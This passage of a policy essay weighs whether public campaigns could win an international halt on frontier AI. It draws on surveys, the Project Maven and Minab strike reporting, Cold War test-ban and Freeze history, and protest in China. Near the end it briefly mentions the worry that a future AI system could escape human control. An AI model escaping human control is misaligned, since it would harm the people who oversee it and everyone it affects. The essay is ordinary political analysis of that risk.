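The polls also don't measure how many people would change their vote over AI, which is what a politician most needs to know. Suppose 64% of a state's voters think AI is moving too fast, but only one in a hundred would switch sides because of it. A senator with a ten-point lead can safely ignore them. A campaign can change this without making AI any less popular, by persuading people who already agree to treat the issue as a reason to vote. All three proposals also concern domestic regulation, and a voter who wants the US government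 to restrain OpenAI may not want a treaty with China.

### Whether people want international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested that last point directly. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents read pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose the one they preferred. To measure how much each feature affected people's choices, the researchers randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

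Safety mattered most to respondents. Across all seven countries, proposals that put it first beat those that favored innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly 56% to 44%. International rules had an advantage over national ones only about a quarter as large, and it came from five of the seven countries. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, though the United States and China are the two countries whose consent a halt most needs.

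Americans were among the strongest supporters of AI regulation and had one of the strongest preferences for safety, but on average they had little preference between American and international rules. Voters who want safety might accept a treaty as the way to get it, but a campaign would have to persuade them that American rules alone are not enough. An average near zero can also hide disagreement among voters. Respondents with more internationalist attitudes liked international rules more, so a treaty campaign might win over some voters and provoke others.

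Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites with everyone else. Their elites were people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, a group closer to political donors than to elected officials. These elites cared less than others about putting safety before innovation and more about government control, but did not differ significantly on international rules. If officials take their cues from such people, as Jacobs and Page's results would suggest, policy will be less cautious than the public wants but no more nationalist.

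An earlier experiment looks more favorable to global rules, mainly because its question was different. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports an experiment run between June and August 2024 in which 45,135 people in six countries, again including the United States and China, chose between hypothetical international agreements on AI. Respondents preferred agreements with many members, United Nations leadership and some means of enforcement. They had no option to keep the rules national, so the results are a good guide to which treaty would win support most easily but a poor one to whether people want a treaty at all. Both surveys predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

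### What people will accept from military AI

A verified halt would have to cover military AI, and here the public is more permissive than campaigners might hope. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. It asked about six uses of military AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human control. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country. Otherwise, people made few distinctions between uses.

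The strongest predictor of support for military uses of AI was believing that AI is generally beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to fully autonomous killing but was a limited predictor of views on other uses. The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose military uses, but those people were more supportive. Perhaps they thought that if AI was dangerous, their own army should have it. This is only a correlation, but it should concern anyone running a campaign that relies on fear, because a message that AI could kill everyone might lead some voters to support a treaty and others to support an arms race.

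In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, participants preferred international to national governance of AI more strongly for warfare than for policing or the workplace. Voters might therefore support a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons without objecting to the targeting software that armies already use.

### Why the security establishment is hard to reach

Public opinion has some influence on military and civilian officials, even on the gravest decisions. *Atomic Responsiveness* presented British parliamentarians and American and British government employees with scenarios in which public support for a nuclear strike varied. High support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. The effect was weaker when they considered whether to retaliate. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences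 on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support also made participants more likely to think that their leaders would order a strike.

But these participants knew what the public thought about the decision in front of them. With military AI, the public often has no opinion on a decision because it does not know that anyone is making one. Secrecy therefore shields officials from public pressure even when they would have listened to it.

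The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, excludes national defense and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Such exemptions make an agreement easier to approve domestically, because defense ministries have less reason to block it. But they would defeat a halt on frontier AI, because a company barred from training a model for commercial customers could train the same model under a military contract.

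Project Maven shows how little a successful protest against a contractor can change. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was one of the contractors. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

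The protest worked because Google needed its engineers, who could easily find other jobs. The Pentagon did not need Google as much. Palantir, a data analysis company with long-standing military and intelligence contracts, took on a leading role, and Maven grew into a system that helps commanders choose targets. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Google's employees had kept one company out of the program for a few years, which may have mattered a good deal to them, but there is little sign that they changed what the military could do.

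When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began and after the congressional elections.

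Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In 2026 the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits it wanted on military uses of its models. Jungherr and colleagues cite the dispute as a sign that military AI has become a public issue. A supplier can draw attention to a question that officials would rather settle in private, but it may know very little about what happens after delivery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

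Voters have some power over such programs through Congress, which controls the military's budget and can demand reports, and through the president, who can order the Pentagon to admit inspectors. Both would have to act against the advice of officials who know far more about the systems than they do. A treaty inspector would also need to see more of those systems than the Pentagon has so far been willing to show the public, and possibly more than it has shown the company that built the model.

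## Checking the claim against protest in the nuclear arms race

Cold War nuclear programs were at least as secret as military AI is now, and the Soviet government suppressed independent protest. Western campaigners could press their own leaders but not the other side's, and AI campaigners today are in roughly the same position. Large Western protests preceded both the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Historians still disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

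### From fallout to test-ban talks

In February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to one man's death. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to trace how public alarm reached the White House. President Eisenhower was personally interested in a halt to testing, but he also worried about his country's image and complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

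The Soviet government had no such movement at home, and it could use the one abroad. In March 1958 it announced a unilateral halt to its tests, which put the United States under great pressure to do the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began negotiations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, broke the moratorium in September 1961 under pressure from his military, and Western protesters had no way to stop him.

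Most Americans supported a halt to nuclear testing only if it was mutual. In 1957, 64% told Gallup that the United States should stop testing if every other country did. A year later, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Gallup asked about stopping without mentioning other countries, and only 28% said yes. Both results appear in the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*.

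The talks stalled over inspections. Experts from both sides agreed in 1958 that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect quite small explosions in the atmosphere. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union, at first about 20 times a year. They later lowered this to eight to ten, and President Kennedy would consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept only two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

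### Norman Cousins as go-between

Norman Cousins edited the magazine *Saturday Review* and had helped found SANE, the leading American group against nuclear testing. In late 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII asked him to visit Khrushchev to improve relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Kennedy also asked him to tell Khrushchev that the president wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way toward them. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *Looking Back* that Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December. Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter with proposals for a test ban.

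The negotiations soon went wrong again. Khrushchev had persuaded the Soviet leadership to accept two or three inspections because he believed this would satisfy Kennedy, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In April 1963, Kennedy sent Cousins back to explain that there had been a misunderstanding. By Cousins's account, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), he and Khrushchev kept repeating the same arguments until Cousins packed his briefcase and said he was going home to admit failure. Khrushchev then told him to sit down and agreed to start again.

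Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and sent him a 16-page draft. The historian Peter Kuznick says in American University's *Norman Cousins* that Kennedy's speechwriters used some of the draft's language and took no advice from the State Department, the CIA or the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces). Kennedy delivered the speech on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by an American president since Roosevelt. By 25 July negotiators in Moscow had agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests stayed legal, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

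How much Cousins mattered is uncertain. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) places his missions in the tradition of Track II talks, which private citizens hold alongside official diplomacy. Pietrobon considers his role important and overlooked, but a small part of the whole. Both leaders had other reasons to want a treaty. The New York Review of Books doubted that public opinion alone could have produced one, and pointed to the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China.

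It is hard to credit this episode to either mass mobilization or elite persuasion alone. SANE helped make nuclear testing a public issue, and leading it gave Cousins some of his standing. But he persuaded Khrushchev in private conversation, which marches could not have replaced.

### What the ratification campaign achieved

According to peace campaigners, 80% of Americans opposed the treaty in August 1963 (Waging Nonviolence, 2013). Kennedy met the organizers of a Citizens Committee on 7 August and gave them his full support. In the campaigners' account, the organizers raised public support to 80% in little more than a month, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

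The polls contradict this. A month before that meeting, Harris (1963) reported in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* that 73% favored a test-ban agreement, about a third of them with conditions such as inspections, and only 17% opposed one. Gallup found in August that 61% wanted the Senate to approve the treaty and 18% did not. The story may come from confusing polls with letters, since Cousins recalled in 1986 that most of Congress's mail had long run against a test ban. Opponents can send most of the mail despite being a minority if they care more, and a senator might reasonably pay more attention to the mail than to the polls.

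Senate support also seems to have grown before the campaign began. In March, Senator Frank Church, a Democrat, thought the Senate would probably reject a test-ban treaty that year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*. By 29 July, officials were predicting between 80 and 83 votes in favor (NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*), and the final count was 80. The committee may have prevented defections, but there is no sign that it won many new votes. The main change since March was to the treaty, which no longer covered underground tests.

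Officials seemed at least as concerned about the military as about the public. At a White House meeting, they agreed that the Senate committees had to hear military views of the treaty (Office of the Historian, *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*). Burr and Montford judge that opposition from the Joint Chiefs in the hearings would have doomed the treaty. The Chiefs approved it after the White House accepted conditions on further testing and better monitoring. In September, as the Senate debate opened, Kennedy agreed to assure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development (NZPA-Reuter, *Senate Begins Debate*).

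The treaty addressed fallout, the public's main complaint, but did little to limit the arms race. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere and made underground tests routine. China refused to sign, viewing the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980.

### The Freeze and the Euromissiles

The second wave of protest began over missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union was deploying a new medium-range missile, the SS-20. In 1979 NATO decided to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, while offering Moscow talks on limiting both sides' missiles. Ronald Reagan then became president, began a huge military buildup and appointed officials who talked about winning a nuclear war. Large movements against the missiles formed in nearly every Western European country, with support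 from social democratic parties. About 200,000 people protested in Bonn when Reagan visited in June 1982.

The American movement instead demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, had proposed this. Many peace groups wanted the United States to stop alone, but she had told them that most Americans would support a mutual halt. Five surveys in 1983 found average support of 72%, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history.

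The Freeze did better with voters than with Congress:

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | 59 in favor |
| March 1982 | 180 Vermont town meetings | 159 in favor |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
| Autumn 1982 | Ten states | Nine in favor, with about 60% of all votes cast |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, as a nonbinding resolution |
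| November 1983 | Senate | Rejected |
| November 1984 | The presidential electorate | Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the Freeze |

A week after the House passed the Freeze resolution, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Because the resolution bound nobody, members could vote for it to please Freeze supporters and then vote for the weapons. Over several years, though, Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted.

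### The case that protest moved Reagan

Wittner argues that the movement succeeded even though Congress never enacted a freeze. His strongest evidence concerns how seriously the White House took the movement. Reagan's communications director, David Gergen, recalled a widespread view in the White House that the Freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Wittner takes the remark from a 1998 study of protest and arms control by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf. The national security official Robert McFarlane organized an interagency group to fight the Freeze and told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days.

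Reagan also changed his language. In April 1982, soon after senators introduced a freeze resolution, he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He was still unfriendly to the freeze movement, and in November he claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it. The FBI later reported that Moscow did not control the movement.

Protest had its clearest effect on the missile talks. Miller's *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article from the time, attributes the start of the talks as early as November 1981 to the strength of antinuclear feeling in Europe. Reagan opened with the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed all of its own. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised it, had little interest in an agreement. Several officials later said that they had expected Moscow to refuse, which would let NATO deploy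 its missiles and blame the Soviets. Wittner reports in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that a State Department official told a British activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

The protests also worked through America's allies. Host governments told Washington that their voters would not accept the missiles unless the talks were serious, and the Dutch government postponed its deployment decision until 1985. Knopf used the INF talks to extend Putnam's model of the two-level game, arguing that it should separate dealings between allies from dealings between adversaries. The distinction matters here because European protesters could not vote in American elections, but Reagan needed their governments' permission to put missiles in their countries.

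Wittner makes his argument for the final step in Boston Review. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, at first refused to settle the missile question unless Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. According to notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership, he called this a response to "the state of public opinion around the world". Reagan could hardly reject a proposal he had been making since 1981, and his secretary of state, George Shultz, thought backing out would be "political dynamite". The two leaders signed the treaty that December, despite objections from many conservatives in Washington and Margaret Thatcher's private doubts.

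On this account, officials borrowed the protesters' demand as propaganda and could not disown it when the other side accepted. This kind of influence is real but unpredictable, since no campaigner in 1981 could have planned on a Soviet leader like Gorbachev.

### The case that something else decided it

One objection is that the Freeze had faded long before the treaty. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, argues that it had real political force in 1982 and 1983 but lost it before Reagan's reelection campaign and failed to influence policy in his second term. Peterson's evidence from the Reagan archives suggests that the White House treated the Freeze mainly as an electoral problem. Its staff tried to split the movement by stressing abortion, an issue on which the Catholic bishops who backed the Freeze agreed with Reagan.

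SDI was a more effective answer. Reagan announced it in March 1983, while the House was debating the Freeze, and spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, argues that Reagan adopted the movement's language to reassure the public. Campaigners found it hard to rally people against a research project, and after September 1984 Gallup asked about SDI instead of the Freeze. Maar agrees that SDI took the movement's momentum, but counts the Freeze as a success because it forced a reluctant administration to rethink arms control. He also attributes the movement's decline partly to the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made Americans less willing to trust Moscow with any agreement.

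If SDI was partly a response to the Freeze, as Peterson and Santese both believe, the protesters helped create an obstacle to the treaty they wanted. Gorbachev's objections to SDI delayed an agreement on the missiles in Europe until 1987. The movement's supporters seldom count this delay against it.

Another explanation is that Western strength deserves the credit. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George H. W. Bush said in 1992, and some historians have also credited the buildup. Wittner replies that Gorbachev and his advisers denied being overawed by American military power, but their denials are weak evidence because former leaders are unlikely to admit that a rival frightened them into a treaty. The simplest argument for crediting Western strength is that Gorbachev gave up Soviet missiles in exchange for American ones already in Europe. If the protesters had kept those missiles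 out, Reagan would have had less to trade.

Another possibility is that the outcome depended mainly on Gorbachev. NATO's missiles began to arrive in late 1983, but the two Soviet leaders before him did not respond by accepting the zero option. Gorbachev went further and halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, which is hard to explain as a response to American strength. He often met Western peace activists, and Wittner attributes much of Gorbachev's thinking to them. Gorbachev also acknowledged a debt to antiwar movements and to scientists. But he had reasons to flatter those movements, and an ailing economy gave him other reasons to end the arms race.

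The evidence supports a more modest version of Wittner's case. Protest helped start the talks early and get the zero option proposed, and it made the offer hard to withdraw. It probably did not cause Gorbachev to accept, except through whatever influence activists had on him personally.

### Whether one-sided pressure helped Moscow

In June 1982, the month of the large New York march, a few Muscovites founded the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, usually called the Moscow Trust Group. The Soviet Union already had an official Peace Committee, which criticized Western weapons. The new group was independent and wanted both governments to disarm. The police harassed its members, and in August the authorities confined one founder, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. He left the country the following year.

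The same government courted protesters abroad. In March 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced he would stop deploying new SS-20s in the European part of Russia. Peterson interprets this as an attempt to weaken Western support for NATO's missiles, and notes that the Kremlin could continue its own buildup without opposition at home.

Western negotiators worried that Moscow would wait for protesters to keep NATO's missiles out rather than give up its SS-20s in exchange. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping NATO's missiles out was worth 10 points to Moscow and that giving up the SS-20s meant losing 6. Accepting the zero option would then bring a net gain of 4, while refusing would bring the full 10 if the protests stopped the missiles. Even if Moscow would get nothing should the protests fail, waiting was better if they had more than a 40% chance of success. If Moscow could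 still accept the original offer later, any chance of success made waiting worthwhile.

The early talks look a lot like this. In March 1983, under pressure from its allies, the United States softened its position and proposed that each side keep an equal number of missiles for the time being. Protest had made the American position more flexible, but the Soviet Union did not accept the offer or move enough for a deal. After deployment began, it no longer made sense to wait for protesters to stop it, and the Soviet Union eventually accepted something close to the first American offer. The theory does not explain why this took four more years and a new Soviet leader.

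But without the protests, the West might not have made that offer. Reagan said that the zero option came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and Perle would have been content with no talks at all. Most plausibly, the protests helped make the agreement possible because they changed the Western offer without canceling the Western missiles. If the European movement had won completely in 1983, the SS-20s might have stayed in place, although Gorbachev might have removed some anyway.

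This objection applied less to the test ban and the Freeze, since both were proposals for the two sides to stop together. A voter could support either one without wanting the United States to disarm first.

### What carries over to AI

The safest lesson for campaigners is to ask for a mutual halt, as PauseAI already does in its requests to chief executives. If American campaigners won strict limits at home while Chinese developers continued, Beijing might see little reason to make concessions for a treaty. Domestic safety rules could still be worthwhile, because they may prevent accidents whatever China does. But campaigners who want them as a step toward a treaty should also consider what the United States would still have to offer.

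The starting positions are less favorable to a freeze than they were in the 1980s. Forsberg could argue that the superpowers were roughly equal, so a freeze would leave neither ahead. A halt to AI development now would hold China in second place. China's refusal to sign the 1963 test ban treaty is a discouraging precedent, since China was also behind then and saw the treaty as a way for the leaders to keep their lead. A treaty that let China catch up before the halt began would be fairer, but it would be very hard to get through the US Senate.

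The test ban was also easier to check than a halt to AI training would be. Negotiators agreed on it after dropping everything that required inspectors. A verified halt would depend on inspectors, like the comprehensive ban they could not agree on. The INF Treaty is more encouraging, because Gorbachev accepted inspectors on Soviet soil, which Khrushchev had feared. Still, inspectors can count missiles and watch workers destroy them. Trained models would be harder to check because a developer can copy them onto another machine.

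Governments and AI companies can also respond to public fear without restraining AI development. SDI offered Americans protection from nuclear weapons without requiring them to trust Moscow. A president who wanted to weaken an AI protest movement could promise defensive AI that would detect and stop dangerous systems, which might appeal to the same frightened voters. A disaster could also help or hurt the movement. Fallout from an American test helped the movement against nuclear testing, while the downing of the Korean airliner hurt the Freeze. An AI disaster that Americans blamed on China might increase support for racing more than support for a treaty.

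The test ban came nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident, and the INF Treaty came eight years after NATO's missile decision. The Freeze was at its height for only about two of those eight years. An AI movement would probably have to stay strong for longer than the Freeze's peak or, while it was strong, win commitments that politicians could not easily abandon later, as European protesters did almost by accident with the zero option. Even then, Chinese leaders would have to agree. Khrushchev and Gorbachev both met Western campaigners. If an AI movement never got such a meeting with Chinese leaders, it would have to rely on them reaching the same conclusion on their own.

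## Judging what public pressure can do inside China

Chinese leaders would be more likely to reach that conclusion if their own citizens pushed them toward it. Even without competitive elections, the government changes policy in response to complaints fairly often, a pattern political scientists call responsive authoritarianism. It listens partly because local officials hide bad news from their superiors and journalists cannot investigate freely, so complaints help Beijing learn about problems before people protest.

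### What censors delete and what officials answer

The posts that Chinese censors delete give a good idea of what the government won't tolerate. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded almost 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, and later checked which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei to an online game. Discussion usually came in bursts, so the researchers identified the event behind each of 87 bursts and compared how much censors deleted during the burst and at other times.

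When posts were about a protest or another event that might bring people together outside government control, the deletion rate rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell slightly for news and government policy. Whether a post criticized the state made no measurable difference. In three cases linked to protest or violence, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether they were hostile to the state or supportive of it. In three controversies not expected to draw crowds, including one about the one-child policy, they deleted about 10%. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which they deleted heavily all the time.

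A Chinese version of PauseAI could agree with everything Beijing says about AI safety and still get into trouble for recruiting members. Chen Fei, an environmental activist, had the central government's backing, but censors removed local posts supporting him, probably because he had a record of organizing people. They also removed a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's housing policy. Yet they left up a blogger's post that called the government of Yulin, a city in northern China, shameless and greedy.

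These data predate Xi Jinping's rise to Party leader in late 2012, and they exclude anything that automatic filters blocked before it appeared. Scholars also disagree about the censors' motive. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of Chinese media censorship, contrasts King and colleagues' explanation with the view that the Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. If that view is right, censors would delete an essay accusing the leadership of steering the country toward an AI disaster even if nobody planned to march, whereas the essay might survive if King and colleagues are right.

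Local officials also worry that citizens will act together. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests on the websites of 2,103 county governments. Each came from a fictional unemployed man who wanted help getting a welfare payment. When the request said nothing more, 32% of counties replied. A hint that he and others in his position might act together raised this to about 42%, and a threat to report the matter to higher officials raised it to about 40%. Claiming long-standing Party membership added about four points, a difference that could be due to chance.

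The hint of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly, but more than half of the counties still ignored it. The replies only gave information, and the researchers did not test whether a real applicant would have received any money.

Both studies suggest that Chinese citizens gain some influence from the possibility that a crowd will form, but may lose it once one does and the authorities turn to breaking it up. Citizens can put pressure on a county government by threatening to complain to the province, but Xi has no superior who could overrule his position on an AI treaty.

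### The delivery riders

The best-documented case of public anger changing Chinese AI policy concerns food delivery. By 2020 two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost all of the Chinese market, and their algorithms assigned orders to about six million riders and set the deadlines. That September the magazine *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publisher, ran a long investigation based on dozens of interviews. Riders described running red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and following routes that led against the traffic or through walls. In Shanghai in the first half of 2017, a rider was injured or killed every two and a half days, according to The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers*.

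Sheehan and Du (2022) report in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that the article had more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month, and that state media joined in the criticism. The companies responded the day after publication. Meituan gave riders eight extra minutes, and Ele.me added a button that let customers offer five more. Critics said the button pushed the problem onto customers. In January 2021, an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over about $770 in unpaid wages.

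That July, seven government agencies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set deadlines, to choose a more moderate one, and to ensure that riders earned at least the minimum wage. In August the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and the rules took effect in March 2022. One clause requires companies that schedule workers by algorithm to protect their pay and rest. The clause is vague, but it forced both companies to describe their systems in a new public registry. According to Meituan's entry, its algorithm calculates four delivery times and shows the customer the longest. An employee at one of the companies confirmed that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

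The article was well timed because the Party had begun to see the big technology companies as too powerful. The Party soon canceled the stock market listing of Ant, a financial company affiliated with Alibaba, and fined Meituan $530 million. Sheehan and Du think that censors might not have tolerated the article a few years earlier. But the police detained riders who tried to organize strikes, even as the government was adopting rules that met some of the riders' complaints.

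It is unclear how much the riders gained. The Next Web says that platforms did little to carry out eight ministries' 2021 labor guidelines and that delivery times kept shrinking, which seems to conflict with Meituan's registry entry. In April 2026 the central offices of the Party and the State Council published a new document on gig workers. The Next Web describes it as binding and says platforms must stop sending orders to anyone who reaches a maximum number of hours, and must negotiate with unions over how their algorithms assign and price work. Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026) calls it "guidelines" that "urge" companies to act. A translation from Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, dates the document to October 2025, so officials may have been working from it for six months before the public saw it.

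The unions are official ones under Party leadership, because China allows no others. They plan to recruit at least 7.5 million gig workers over five years, according to China Daily's *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections* (2026). That is less than 4% of the 200 million or more platform workers counted by The Next Web. The April document also sets a goal of having Party organizations cover all such workers by 2027, according to China Daily's Chinese-language site. The government is giving riders some of what they wanted while preventing anyone else from organizing them.

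In October the labor ministry followed with draft rules, which would be the first at ministry level to protect workers whom a platform manages without fully employing them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026). A company would have to answer complaints about pay or account bans within 48 hours, and a person would have to review any decision to ban a worker (Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026)). Public comments closed on 8 November. CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) cites analysts who warn that financial pressure and weak enforcement could limit the rules' effect.

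Public anger led to small concessions from the companies within a day and draft regulation within a year, but detailed labor rules were still in draft after six years. The recent measures may also have more to do with the economy than with the riders, since Beijing wants low-paid workers to spend more.

### How Chinese AI rules are made

The riders' clause went into a regulation that Beijing was already preparing for other reasons. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) follows the rules on recommendation algorithms back to a news app called Toutiao. In 2016 its founder told an interviewer that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push any values on its users. The Party had always been able to decide which stories were prominent, and could hold an editor responsible when it disliked the editor's choice. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, attacked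 the app repeatedly, and in 2018 regulators blocked downloads for three weeks.

Sheehan compares the policy process to a funnel with four layers. Outside events create a problem, and the ideology of Xi and the Party determines how officials see it. Academics, journalists and companies then argue over solutions, and ministries write the rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the general direction but does not seem to work on specific AI rules, which leaves mid-level officials a lot of room to listen to others. For example, technology companies persuaded these officials to regulate "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

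The process can be quick. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from an old television drama. The video went viral and many people objected. Two months later, a legislative committee announced changes to the civil code that banned using technology to fake someone's likeness.

This openness is mostly limited to details in areas where the Party already wants rules. Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion. The top leadership would also decide on any frontier AI treaty, so a magazine article that can influence a mid-level internet regulator might have little effect on that decision.

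### The protests against zero-COVID

The protests of November 2022 are the best test of whether Chinese citizens can change a major central policy by protesting openly, which the riders' case does not show. For almost three years China had used lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine to suppress COVID-19, a policy Xi had personally championed. On 24 November an apartment fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, which had spent months under lockdown, and many people believed that the restrictions had slowed the rescue. Over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities and on many university campuses. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

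The policy was already failing before the protests. The government had relaxed some of the rules on 11 November. The Omicron variant was spreading too fast to contain, testing was draining local budgets, and the economy was weak. According to European officials, Xi told the president of the European Council in early December that the protesters were mainly frustrated students, and that Omicron was less deadly than earlier variants. The protests probably affected when the policy ended more than whether it ended. The government reopened at the start of winter, when many old people still lacked a booster dose, and it is unlikely to have planned that timing.

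The police later tracked down participants and held some for months. The protests left behind no open organization in China that could make further demands.

Still, the lockdown protests are the strongest evidence that open protest can influence a policy associated with Xi himself. The conditions would be hard to repeat for AI. Hundreds of millions of people had experienced a lockdown. The protesters were also asking the government to end a policy that was harming it more every month, whereas supporters of a halt to frontier AI would be asking it to give up something it wants.

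### Whether frontier AI fits the pattern

Public pressure in China has worked best when people could see who was being hurt, they could blame a company or a local official, and giving way did not weaken the Party. The delivery riders and the face-swapping video fit this pattern well. Zero-COVID fits less well because some protesters blamed Xi, but the harm was exceptionally widespread.

Some AI harms fit this pattern too. If a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide, or a company replaced its staff with AI and refused to pay severance, Chinese journalists could probably report it and regulators might well respond. But PauseAI worries that a future system will escape human control, and that danger has no victims yet. Experts can warn officials about it in private, as some Chinese scientists do, but a public outcry usually needs victims. The blame would also fall on a national strategy that the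 leadership has endorsed. And the obvious way to campaign for a treaty is to build an organization with allies abroad, which is the kind of activity the authorities are quickest to suppress.

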